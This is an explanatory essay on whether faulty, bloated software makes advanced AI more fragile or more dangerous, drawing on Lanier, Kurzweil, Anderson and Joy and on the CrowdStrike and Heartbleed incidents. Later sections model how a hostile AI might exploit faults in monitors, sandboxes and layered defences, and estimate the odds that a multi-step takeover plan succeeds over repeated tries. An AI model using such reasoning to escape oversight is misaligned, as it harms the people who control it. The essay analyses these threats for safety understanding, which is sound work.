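# Whether buggy, bloated software makes advanced AI less dangerous or more fragile

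## The question and its terms

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software that depends on a great deal of other software, including the libraries that do their arithmetic, the operating systems of the computers that host them, and the programs through which they interact with the outside world. Most of this is ordinary commercial or open-source code, which is full of mistakes and often far larger than its job requires. Among people who think that AI could one day do harm on a large scale, some expect bad software to reduce the danger, because a dangerous system would fail because of it before getting far. Others expect it to increase the danger, because a capable system could use the mistakes to break into computers or get past the controls around it. A third view is that mistakes stay in software because removing them costs money, so anyone with enough cheap labour could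 remove them.

In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier takes the hopeful view. He imagines superintelligent robots about to consume humanity and jokes in parentheses that "our dear old species will likely be saved by a Windows crash". This raises the question of whether the kind of mistake that freezes an office computer could stop a dangerous AI. The word "bug" is too loose to answer it. In everyday speech it can mean a mistake in a program, the crash that the mistake causes, or a security flaw that lets an attacker in, and these occur together less often than one might think.

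### One missing check

A hypothetical program asks for a customer's name and reserves 64 characters of memory for the answer, but the programmer forgot to make it check whether the name fits. For years every name fits and nobody notices the mistake. Then a clerk accidentally pastes a whole address list into the box. The program copies all of it, overwrites whatever lies beyond the reserved space in memory, and crashes. Some months later a stranger sends a "name" of exactly the right length for its last part to overwrite the address of the instruction that the program will run next. Instead of crashing, the program runs the stranger's instructions.

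The missing line is a *fault* (also called a bug or a defect), which is a mistake in code or configuration, whether or not it has ever caused trouble. The crash is a *failure*, which occurs when running software does something other than what it should. Engineers have long distinguished the two. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it. Between fault and failure they place an *error*, a part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure. The overwritten memory, for example, may have held nothing that the program would use again, in which case the error would cause no failure. Whether a faulty program fails therefore depends heavily on its *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in use. *Defect density*, the number of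 known or estimated faults per thousand lines of code, does not take that mix into account.

The fault is also a *vulnerability*, because the stranger could use the missing check to make the program do what its owner forbids. The crafted name is an *exploit*, a working way to use the vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. The *patch gap* is the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the installation of its fix on most machines.

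The example is close to a real case. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) began in the late 1980s, when one of the three computer scientists was working from home over a telephone line during a rainstorm. Noise on the line kept adding stray characters to what he typed, and these crashed basic everyday programs. The three then wrote a random character generator, named fuzz, and fed its output to 88 utilities across seven versions of the Unix operating system. On every version they tested, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. One of the faults came from reading input without checking its length, the same practice that had given the Internet worm of 1988 one of its ways into computers. Fuzz testing is still in use. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026)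 applied it to ten Linux utilities that an AI had written from scratch, and found fewer memory errors but more hangs than in the human-written versions.

The original experiment counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program that ended normally with the wrong answer passed. The experiment would therefore have missed a *silent fault*, which degrades or changes results without a crash or an error message.

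### The same mistake with opposite results

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update for its Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of attack, and Windows machines around the world crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new version of the sensor introduced a template with 21 fields but the code that filled the template supplied only 20 values. The mismatch caused no trouble for five months because every test and every early update had a wildcard (an entry that matches anything) in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read that value. The July update had a real criterion there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value and went past the end of the list. Because the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system, the error crashed Windows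 itself. CrowdStrike added the missing check on the list's length six days later.

That fault caused an enormous failure, but an attacker apparently could not have exploited it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company's own analysis and a third-party review both reached this conclusion. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but it is plausible because the sensor read memory that it should not have read and did not write to it.

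Ten years earlier, a similar missing check had the opposite effect. In April 2014 OpenSSL (2014), a code library that encrypts traffic between computers, disclosed the flaw known as Heartbleed. Its code for the "heartbeat", a feature that keeps a connection alive, lacked a bounds check, so anyone at the other end of a connection could read up to 64 kilobytes of memory. *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an alert from the United States' cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that an attacker could repeat this until they obtained passwords or secret keys. Here too the program read past the end of its data, but it did not need to crash, and an attacker who wanted more data had good reason to prefer that it kept running.

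So the form of a mistake is a poor guide to its consequences. A reader who saw only the two missing checks, without knowing what data lay past the end of each list or who could request it, would have had trouble guessing which one would disable computers and which one would leak secrets stored on them.

### Bloat and Wirth's law

*Bloat* is the code, features and dependencies in a program that its users do not need. A dependency is someone else's software that the program relies on. Bloat differs from a fault because an unneeded feature may work perfectly. This report discusses them together because every extra line is another place for a mistake, and an intruder may be able to reach a mistake in a feature that no legitimate user opens.

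The classic complaint about software bloat is "A Plea for Lean Software" by the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995). He recalled that around 1970 an interactive text editor needed as little as 8,000 bytes of storage, and a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, had to fit into 32 kilobytes. By 1995, editors took up a hundred times as much and compilers ran to megabytes, though their basic tasks had not changed. Wirth summed up the trend in a sentence now known as Wirth's law, which he credited to his colleague Martin Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Lanier calls the same trend a "reverse Moore's Law", a reference to the steady exponential growth of computing power. He connects it with *brittleness*, his word for software's tendency to break outright instead of degrading gradually.

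Wirth blamed vendors who adopted almost any feature customers asked for, designs that forced every customer to take every feature, and above all time pressure, which encourages quick additions over careful simplification. He offered Oberon as evidence that software could be leaner. He and one colleague built the complete system within three years, and its core, including the editor and compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. The comparison is somewhat generous to Oberon, because its basic version lacked the graphics and icons that many users wanted. The law is also not a measurement, and Wirth himself described such laws as "neither provable nor refutable".

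There is little doubt, though, that software is getting larger. In his update of the essay, *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), Bert Hubert complains of 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs, which is well over a thousand times the size of the Oberon core, and of simple products that import 1,600 dependencies of unknown origin. Hubert treats poor security as the product of the quality of the code and the amount of it. On that view, a developer who writes better code but ships much more of it may end up no safer.

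### What an AI system consists of

A present-day AI system is built around its *weights*, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. On their own, they are a file on a disk and do nothing. Training code produces them by running the network on data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers. Serving code loads the finished weights and computes answers to requests. When the system works as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps instead of only answering, other programs give it tools to run commands, open web pages, edit files or send messages. All of these programs run on operating systems, usually across many machines. The *AI stack* is all the ordinary software that trains, serves, connects and monitors a model, including the operating systems.

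Machine learning software has many layers. In *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) studied TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks for building and running neural networks. TensorFlow had grown by about 0.5 million lines of code a year and PyTorch by about 0.4 million, and most of the added lines stayed in place. The frameworks call on libraries from the chip maker Nvidia, many of which Nvidia did not originally design for machine learning. Developers commonly pack everything into a container, which bundles a program with all that it needs to run. They build containers in layers on top of other people's, so each container inherits any bloat in the layers below. One official TensorFlow container had 39 layers and a compressed size of 2.67 gigabytes. Some of the bloat is code that training needs but serving does not, such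 as the code that calculates how to adjust the weights.

These figures describe general-purpose tools from a few years ago, and a large AI developer may run a leaner or more unusual stack of its own. But they give an idea of how much conventional code surrounds the part people usually call "the AI".

A model can also behave badly when that code has no faults. Training can go exactly as the programmers intended and still produce a model that gives false answers or pursues a harmful aim. That is a problem with what the developers trained, not a "fault" as the term is used here. However, a fault in the training code can change the model's weights, and the effect remains after someone repairs the code.

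### Where a fault can sit

If the serving code lacks the length check, a strange request can crash the server, and the AI stops answering. Lanier's joke calls to mind this case, in which the fault is in the AI's own stack. But a crash is only one possible result, since an outsider might exploit the same fault to read or steal the weights.

The same fault could also occur in a safeguard, such as a monitor that reads the AI's output and raises an alarm, or a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment that limits what a program can touch. If an odd piece of output crashes the monitor, the AI may stop or keep running unwatched, depending on what the developers chose earlier, perhaps without much thought. If the fault is a vulnerability, the AI itself could exploit it. Safeguards are software too and have mistakes at the usual rate. Both of the real cases above were faults in protective software.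 CrowdStrike's sensor crashed the machines it was there to defend, and OpenSSL leaked secrets from the servers whose traffic it encrypted.

The remaining place is the outside software that the AI acts on, such as a bank's website or a factory's control system. If the bank's website crashes, the AI may be unable to finish its task, but the crash also harms the bank. A vulnerability in outside software gives the AI a way into a system that its owner meant to keep closed.

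The AI's stack, its safeguards and its targets can overlap. A container is part of the AI's stack, but it can also be a safeguard because it separates a program from the rest of the machine. Linux may run underneath the AI, its monitor and its target, so a single fault in Linux could be present in all three places. Whether that fault hinders or helps the AI then depends on which copy first receives the input that triggers it.

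### More fragile, less dangerous

The claim that bad software will make AI fragile is different from the claim that it will make AI less dangerous. Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as the continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. In these terms, a fragile system is unreliable and a dangerous one is unsafe. Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish a fail-stop system, which fails (to an acceptable extent) only by halting, from a fail-safe system, whose failures are all minor. Halting is safe only when nothing bad follows from it. If a text editor halts, someone loses a paragraph, but if an AI in charge of a power grid halts, a city could lose its electricity.

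A fault can make an AI less dangerous without making it more fragile, or more fragile without making it less dangerous. If the serving code crashes once a day and restarts within a minute, the AI is fragile but hardly less dangerous. Heartbleed made servers dangerous to their users but did not stop them from running. A silent fault in training might produce a weaker model that never crashes, which would lower the danger with no visible fragility. It might instead spoil the training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, which would make the model more dangerous. And if a crash disables a monitor while the AI keeps running, the whole system becomes both more fragile and more dangerous.

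A crash can rescue people in the way Lanier imagines only if it disables the AI but leaves the safeguards working, comes before the harm, reaches every copy that matters, and lasts. The crash of July 2024 is about the closest the world has come to a global Windows crash, but its reach was limited. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. It did not last either. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99 per cent of Windows sensors were back online, by CrowdStrike's comparison with the time before the update. The recovery figure deserves less weight because the people who repaired those computers wanted them back, whereas Lanier's robots have to beg the humans they were about to consume for a reboot. His rescue lasts only as long as no person or other machine reboots them.

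## The case that faulty software will hold advanced AI back

Lanier's joke about a Windows crash is part of a serious argument. He wrote *One Half a Manifesto* in 2000 against a group of technologists who expected computers to become ultra-intelligent masters of the physical world, possibly by about 2020, and to push humanity aside. He thought they had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, and the essay explains why he expected real computers to fall short of their predictions. Edge published it with replies from other scientists and writers.

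### Why Lanier expected software to fall behind

Lanier grants that hardware improves exponentially, with computation getting about twice as fast for the same price every year and a half, but he sees nothing similar in software. He admits that this is a little unfair, since speech recognition, translation and large databases had all improved. His example is an indexing program, which reads through all of a computer's files in advance so that it can search them quickly. In about 1990, indexing took an hour on his laptop. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop, but he had to leave the indexing running overnight.

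He gives several reasons. The work a program must do often grows faster than its data. A program that compares every file with every other makes 45 comparisons for ten files but 190 for twenty, so even a machine twice as fast would take longer to finish. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and in the indexing case disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. As a program grows, more of it is *legacy code*, old code that newer parts depend on and that would cost too much to replace. Pieces from different periods rarely fit together exactly, and since software "breaks before it bends", two pieces that nearly fit may not work at all.

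Lanier returned to this problem in 2006 in *The Gory Antigora*, an essay for Cato Unbound, using the computer file as his example. Until the mid-1980s, some influential computer scientists opposed dividing data into files because they foresaw that files would be incompatible with one another. Unix, Windows and the Macintosh all used files anyway. So much software now depends on files that Lanier finds it easier to imagine physicists giving up the photon than programmers giving up the file.

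Some of Lanier's colleagues answered that one quickly changing layer of a computer would be enough, given growing computing power. A neural network running on Linux might grow until it had an insight and rewrote the operating system beneath it. Lanier replies that in every known case a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs adapt to new drugs quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can quickly write a new applet (a small program that runs inside a web page), but it will look much like everyone else's.

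Lanier instead expects "a planet of helpdesks". If hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, maintaining all those computers would occupy almost everyone alive. He sees this as partly good news, calling the maddening features of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival". Besides holding back robots, bad software would keep genetic engineering difficult and expensive, which would delay the cheap biological weapons that the computer scientist Bill Joy had recently warned about in *Wired*.

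The helpdesks support the argument better than the crash does, since a reboot would undo the crash. If computers need constant attention from people, then a machine that got rid of people would not last long. In the 2006 essay, Lanier argues that a program runs only as long as the layers of software around it match it perfectly, and that large numbers of people, most of them barely paid for it, keep those layers in order. "Every program is therefore mortal," he writes. This is a better reason for optimism than the joke, although an AI that harmed some people while paying others would still have people to maintain it. The argument also assumes that the AI could not do the maintenance itself, which depends on why software needs so much of it.

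### Human error or the nature of software

The fundamental question in Lanier's Edge essay is whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or whether the difficulty is "intrinsic to the nature of software itself." He adds that no question matters more to the future of mankind if the predictions of superintelligent machines are at all credible. If people write bad software because they are forgetful and impatient, a machine without those flaws could write good software, and his argument would give no reason to think bad software would hold it back, but if the difficulty is intrinsic, even a superintelligent programmer would run into it.

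He does not claim to have settled the matter. He offers what he calls "metaphorical support" for the view that the difficulty is intrinsic. If each species is a kind of program, then evolution is a programmer that has never found a way to work fast, perhaps because a very complicated system has so many possible variations and so few viable ones. The analogy is suggestive at best. His stronger point is that some failings of human programmers might persist even if non-human agents wrote the code. Planning ahead to make the next programmer's job easier takes time and money, so each programmer does whatever works now, and deadlines make the habit worse. An AI working to a deadline has much the same reason to leave messy code behind, and AI-written programs do have faults, such as the hangs that Shafique and colleagues found in AI-written Linux utilities. But a failing that comes from the price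 of a programmer's time could ease if that time became cheaper.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's targets, replied in *One Half an Argument* (Edge, 2001). Lanier had written that getting computers to do complex tasks reliably, "without crashes or security breaches, is essentially impossible". Kurzweil pointed to the software that lands aircraft and monitors patients in critical care, which is complex and rarely breaks down. He knew of no aeroplane crash caused by automated landing software. These examples refute "impossible", but leave standing Lanier's weaker claim that engineers can approach reliability only at great expense. They also do not show that an AI would run on software of that quality. Developers of machine learning frameworks do not work to the standards used for landing systems, and could not finish the frameworks if they did.

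Kurzweil also disputed the complaint about slowness. In the same Edge reply, he argued that faster chips would soon remove the delays if users froze their software's features, but that users prefer to use the extra speed for new functions. He invited anyone who missed the software of fifteen years earlier to try getting some work done with it. If he and Wirth are right that people choose bloat, a machine with different priorities could avoid it.

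Kurzweil's own figures show the gap between hardware and software that Lanier described. Drawing on forty years of developing software, Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years and that the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. He meant this as evidence of progress, but over 24 years those rates would multiply productivity by 16 and price-performance by almost 17 million. Their real disagreement was over whether the gap mattered. Kurzweil thought that engineers would get the software of intelligence by studying how the brain works and copying its methods, rather than inventing it all themselves.

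The open-source advocate Eric Raymond disputed the biology instead. In the 2006 essay, Lanier had argued that a small change to an animal's genes usually has little or no effect on the animal, and that this smoothness gives evolution a signal to follow. A small change to a program, by contrast, too often causes a crash from which nobody learns anything. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*, Raymond answered that nobody could believe in this smoothness after seeing the effect of a single mutation in a fruit fly's homeobox genes, which help to lay out its body. He thought people overlook the failures because most of the victims die unseen in the womb.

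The two accounts are compatible, because Lanier was describing the typical mutation and Raymond the disastrous ones. But Raymond's point weakens Lanier's case in a way Raymond does not mention. If nature's code is brittle too, then brittle code has already produced intelligence at least once. Evolution did this by making many copies and losing the ones that failed, which is wasteful but does not require any single copy to be reliable.

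Raymond also accused Lanier of mistaking the faults of Microsoft Windows for the faults of software in general. Linux and Mac users had far less trouble, he wrote, so making software robust must come down to "engineering problems, albeit rather difficult ones". Raymond called himself a Linux fan, and Heartbleed was later found in the kind of open-source code he was defending. Still, the large computers that train and serve AI models mostly run Linux, so a literal Windows crash would not affect them.

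### Programs that rewrite themselves

In many accounts of AI risk, a *seed AI*, a program just capable enough to improve its own code, rewrites itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than any human. One objection is that a rewrite will eventually contain a fault that stops the program from running, leaving it unable to repair itself.

If an AI rewrites its own code *n* times, and each rewrite has a probability *p* of causing a fatal fault, its chance of surviving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent after 100 rewrites and less than 1 per cent after 500. But the formula keeps *p* fixed, and a program that gets better at programming ought to make fewer mistakes. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved with every rewrite, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would fall nearly that fast, since a more capable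 program may also be more complicated.

Backups weaken the argument more than falling error rates do. The AI can keep its old version, write the new one as a separate program and test it. If the new version crashes, the old one keeps running and the AI has lost only time. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes roughly this kind of self-improvement, in which a system with some scientific competence engineers and tests its own replacement. Some program still has to detect the crash and return to the old version, and a fault in that program could be fatal. But it can be small, and the AI doesn't need to rewrite it.

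Even if an AI kept no backups of itself, its developers probably would. Most programs crash the first few times they are run, though users rarely see this because they get the debugged versions. A first seed AI would very likely crash too, and the people who had spent years building it would presumably fix the fault and run it again. The crash would therefore only delay the AI, though the delay could be long because a program that changes its own code is harder to debug.

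Backups help much less against silent faults. Suppose a rewrite makes the AI slightly worse at judging later rewrites. The new version runs, passes its tests and replaces the old one, and by the time anyone notices the decline, every recent backup may contain the same fault. A self-improving program could stall or decay this way without crashing. Silent faults therefore offer more hope than crashes of keeping AI harmless, though a faulty rewrite could also change the AI's aims.

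Some versions of the argument rely on mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the *halting problem* has no general solution, meaning that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist. Similar proofs cover almost every interesting question about what programs do, so it may seem that an AI could never know whether its next version would work.

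This conclusion does not follow. Turing's theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones. For example, it is easy to prove that a program which prints the numbers from one to ten and then ends will stop. *Formal verification*, in which a machine checks a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification, does the same for much harder cases. A self-improving AI also writes the candidate programs it has to judge, so it can stick to designs it can prove things about. It could even use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as it discarded every rewrite that got this answer. It would miss some good rewrites, but no theorem prevents it from improving itself this way.

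The amount of computation needed is a more serious obstacle. Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Yampolskiy groups it with methods that search through possible programs for one with such a proof. In theory an exhaustive search will find a better program if there is one, but in practice it needs far too much computation. He also cites the researchers Nivel and Thorisson, who hold that a program that writes its own code has to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable. A real self-improving AI would therefore probably rely heavily on tests, which miss some errors. But human programmers are also subject to Turing's theorem and mostly work without proofs, and they still manage to replace old versions of their software with better ones.

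Self-improvement might also stall even in software without faults. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and soon nothing. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that AIs would choose to improve themselves, because an improved AI would threaten its original in the same way that a smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. Salib does not think that self-improvement would be technically impossible, or even difficult. All of these arguments concern only one route to a dangerous AI, because, as Salib notes, humans might build one without any help from AIs.

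### How Lanier's premises have fared

Lanier was right that legacy code would persist. In 2000 he complained that the great hope of the software world was Linux, a remake of the Unix system he had hated in the 1970s, and today's AI runs largely on Linux. His essay ended with several possible futures, including one in which tiny robots everywhere ran old software, "linux, say", and he thought the main result might be some good video games. He wrongly assumed that an old operating system would limit the machine running it. The operating system did not stop neural networks from learning to write essays and computer programs, so they never had to rewrite it.

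Training is also the clearest counterexample to Lanier's rule that fast-changing layers cannot change very much. It changes a network's weights and leaves nearly all the surrounding code unchanged, yet the same code with different weights can produce gibberish or a competent translation. Lanier had assumed that somebody would have to write the software of intelligence, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that humans could. Humans still have not written it in the sense he meant, because they wrote the training programs and training produced the rest.

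The weights are not brittle in Lanier's sense either. A small change to them usually changes the network's output only a little, and standard training methods depend on this because they improve the network through many small adjustments. Lanier saw the same smoothness in DNA and thought software lacked it. Kurzweil had the better argument here. He wrote in the Edge reply that neural nets and similar methods could make a system more complex "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems". He was less right about how such systems would be built, since today's language models learned from huge amounts of text and were not based on a detailed map of the brain.

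Lanier had allowed for this possibility. By 2003 he suspected that some of the foundations of computer science were "fundamentally askew" (Lanier 2003, *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality*), and he was looking for a way to make software less brittle. *Phenotropic Programming* (Lewis 2018) describes his proposal, in which the parts of a program would recognise one another's states by classifying patterns instead of relying on codes that matched perfectly. An AI agent that reads an unexpected error message and tries a different command does something quite close to this, and it can connect programs that weren't designed to work together.

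In the Cato Unbound essay, Lanier wrote that brittle software would have "a huge dampening effect on any hyper-speed takeoff plans of the digital elite". He was thinking of rich people who use technology to become almost a separate species, but the reasoning applies equally well to machines. He added that if someone eliminated brittleness, the scenario would become possible or even normal. Some of that protection has since gone, because the part of an AI system that does the thinking is no longer brittle, although the conventional code it runs on can still break. Lanier's prediction of a planet of helpdesks has not come true either. The twenty or thirty years he gave it are nearly over, and most people do other work.

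Lanier has meanwhile moved to a different argument. In *The Myth of AI* (Lanier, 2014), he attacked the belief that computers will inevitably surpass people and take over, and he later called questions about an AI takeover "ridiculous", according to Landymore's *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*. But he does not think people are safe. In an interview with UnHerd after the GPT models arrived, he said that he was "not anti-doomist" and that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He thought people would do this by trusting the software too much. He compared AI to the flight-correction software behind two fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes, and blamed the disasters on how Boeing sold and documented the software and trained pilots to use it.

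In the 2000 manifesto, faulty software would have protected people however foolishly they behaved, whereas the danger Lanier now describes comes from their foolishness, which reliable software might even encourage. He has also warmed to the technology. He told UnHerd that he loved the idea of computers becoming more flexible. In Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), he calls the tool at the core of AI useful and rejects the picture of it as an "alien angel" that will save or kill us, because he sees it as a large-scale collaboration among the people whose work it draws on. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports that he also claims problems of security and quality become tractable once developers look inside the black box and find those people's work there. That might improve a model's output, but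 it would not reveal a missing length check in the underlying code.

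## The case that faulty software makes advanced AI more dangerous

Lanier's hope depends on a dangerous AI running into faults by accident, as a clerk might by pasting an address list into a name field. Critics point out that such an AI could also search other people's software for faults and exploit them. They add that the programs meant to stop it would have faults too.

### Searching for faults

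In his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes two imaginary computers. On "Murphy's computer", a program has to keep working despite random errors, and many important programs do. On "Satan's computer", a phrase he took from Anderson, an intelligent adversary keeps trying to make the program fail in the worst way at the worst time.

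The difference matters most for rare faults. If one input in a billion makes a program misbehave, its users will hardly ever notice, and its makers may reasonably leave the fault alone. But an attacker who identifies that input can send it every time. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2001), Schneier adds that a vulnerability poses little danger while nobody knows about it. Software can therefore become more dangerous without getting any worse, if more people search it for vulnerabilities or search more skilfully. A capable AI could increase both the amount of searching and the skill behind it, since its owner could run many copies of it and it might be good at searching.

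In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson uses a numerical example to show the advantage of an attacker searching for bugs. He imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. A bug turns up about every thousand hours of testing, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000, which gives him a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. This looks like a slip, because Anderson's inputs imply only about 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance. The corrected figures strengthen his argument, since Brian does ten thousand times as much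 testing as Paddy and has still almost certainly missed the bug Paddy found.

Anderson considers three things that might help Brian. First, perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers. That would be a serious obstacle for someone working in his spare time, but less of one for an AI that can run as 100 copies. Second, a single fix, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Third, the makers could keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to find all the bugs in it, though Anderson doubted they would, because this would make applications harder to write.

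The model favours Paddy by treating every bug as equally hard to find. In practice, testers find the obvious bugs first, so Brian would already have found many of the bugs that were easy enough for Paddy to find, and the overlap would be larger than 1 per cent. But the model also puts Paddy at a disadvantage, because he tests at random. A clever attacker reads the code, guesses where its author was careless and tests there.

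### One opening in a hundred components

A system made of good components may still be unsafe. Suppose it has 100 components, each with a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault that an intruder can use. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one usable fault. Halving the fault rate in every component would be a considerable achievement, but it would lower that chance only to 63 per cent.

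This assumes that the intruder finds any fault that exists, that one fault is enough, and that the components' faults are independent of one another. The second assumption matters most. Suppose the designers arrange the same components, with the same faults, as four layers of 25, and an intruder has to get through all four. Each layer has about a 40 per cent chance of containing a usable fault, but the chance that all four do is only about 2.5 per cent. This is the idea behind *layered defence*, in which an AI that broke out of its sandbox would still face a monitor, a locked-down network and other barriers.

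Layers help this much only if they fail independently, and in software they often don't. The Atlantic (2017) traces the standard view of engineering failures to the years just after the Second World War, when engineers worked with electromechanical systems and made a machine reliable by making its parts reliable. A spare engine is useful because two engines seldom wear out in the same hour, but a spare copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original and will fail on the same input. If all four layers run on one operating system, which also has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that opens everything above it, the intruder's chance of success rises from 2.5 to 4.4 per cent, so the one shared component adds almost as much risk as the other hundred combined.

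Extra layers also add code, and a stack of monitors and sandboxes is harder to manage than a single one. The Atlantic quotes the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who thinks engineers are trying to build systems "beyond our ability to intellectually manage". A new layer can even introduce a vulnerability, as OpenSSL did for the servers that relied on it.

### Safeguards come from the same industry

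Some people who fear AI are alarmed by the state of ordinary software. If programmers cannot make a note-taking program whose internal links keep working, they ask, how will the same industry build controls for a machine far cleverer than its makers? The argument is weak as it stands, because a broken link does little harm to the program's maker, and the landing software that Kurzweil mentioned shows that programmers can do much better when failure has serious consequences.

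In *AI risk, again*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) played down the danger of a sudden AI takeover. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blog post written in reply, quotes his view that the transition to an AI economy would probably last about a decade, which seemed to him plenty of time for standard testing of big computer systems to reveal alignment problems (signs that an AI is not pursuing its owners' goals). He also described nearly all of today's computer systems as "very well tested" to ensure they serve their owners' goals.

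Zachary Pruckowski objected that current software is "already very imperfect and buggy". He cited two vulnerabilities that he thought testing should have caught. Heartbleed went undiscovered in OpenSSL for about two years, and Log4Shell lasted about seven years, by his count, in Log4j, a library that programs use to record what they do. Thousands of programs had included Log4j without much thought. He also pointed out that only one or two people maintained OpenSSL, although much of the internet depended on it. A dangerous AI might likewise come from a small start-up or an underfunded foundation with weaker testing than a large company has.

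The examples do not quite contradict Hanson, who was writing about whether systems serve their owners "across [their] domains of usage". For most of those two years OpenSSL encrypted traffic as its users wanted. It failed only when someone sent a request that no honest user would send. But safeguards exist to deal with dishonest users, so Hanson's kind of testing leaves out the cases that matter for them.

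The commenters on the blog post also argued about whether the market would correct this. One conceded that chip design, medicine and aerospace test more rigorously than other fields, but saw "a constant stream of software failures" even there. Another answered that businesses track revenue in great detail and would soon investigate if unhappy customers were leaving. The first replied that firms can rarely tell how much a particular bug costs them, and that customers often put up with bugs because switching is expensive and there are few alternatives. Companies watch their payment pages closely because a fault there shows up in the accounts, but the accounts don't show whether a monitor that never raises an alarm is broken or has had nothing to report.

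Bill Joy, who wrote much of the Berkeley version of Unix and was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had drawn a similar lesson from his own career. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls spending twenty years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and reports that "they are not nearly there yet". For most of that time he thought much as Lanier did, and the fragility of software and hardware made intelligent machines seem very far off. He changed his mind when he learned that computers might be a million times more powerful by 2030.

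Joy and Lanier therefore agreed that software was bad, but Lanier expected the dangerous machines to fail. Joy expected people to build them anyway and to be wrong about how well they could control them, because "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He did not trust technical defences either. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system to protect the biosphere from runaway self-copying machines. Joy objected that nothing could stop this system from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere itself. In a milder failure of the same kind, CrowdStrike's sensor crashed the computers it was protecting.

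Joy never quite explains why poor design would make the controls fail but leave the machine working. The best answer in his essay is self-replication. He writes that a bomb explodes only once, while one robot can become many, so a badly made machine might do great harm even if only a few copies worked. But he admits that programs copying themselves across a network had so far, at worst, disabled machines or brought the network down.

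He also moves closer to Lanier's view at the end. He had always believed that more reliable software would make the world safer, but he writes that he would be morally obliged to stop working on it if he came to believe the opposite, and that "I can now imagine such a day may come." That worry makes sense only if unreliable software has been limiting something dangerous.

### How many failures a plan can survive

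The 87 per cent figure is the chance that a way in exists. An AI that wanted to do great harm would have to get in and then do many other things. Lanier's side can argue that if a plan has 30 steps and each works 90 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). The true success rate per step might be lower, since an AI would probably be worst at tasks unlike anything in its training, such as taking over the world. It might also be higher, because developers have commercial reasons to train their models in planning, persuasion and computer security.

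A 4 per cent chance of success is poor protection if the AI can keep trying. If it makes fifty independent tries and nobody notices, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 per cent. If each failed try has a 10 per cent chance of being noticed, and detection stops the AI for good, its chance of success falls to about 31 per cent. The table gives the results for other detection rates, and for an AI that completes each step 95 per cent of the time.

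| Chance that a failed try is noticed and ends the attempt | Success within 50 tries, 90% per step | Success within 50 tries, 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 76% | 96% |
| 10% | 31% | 73% |
| 50% | 8% | 35% |
| 100% | 4% | 21% |

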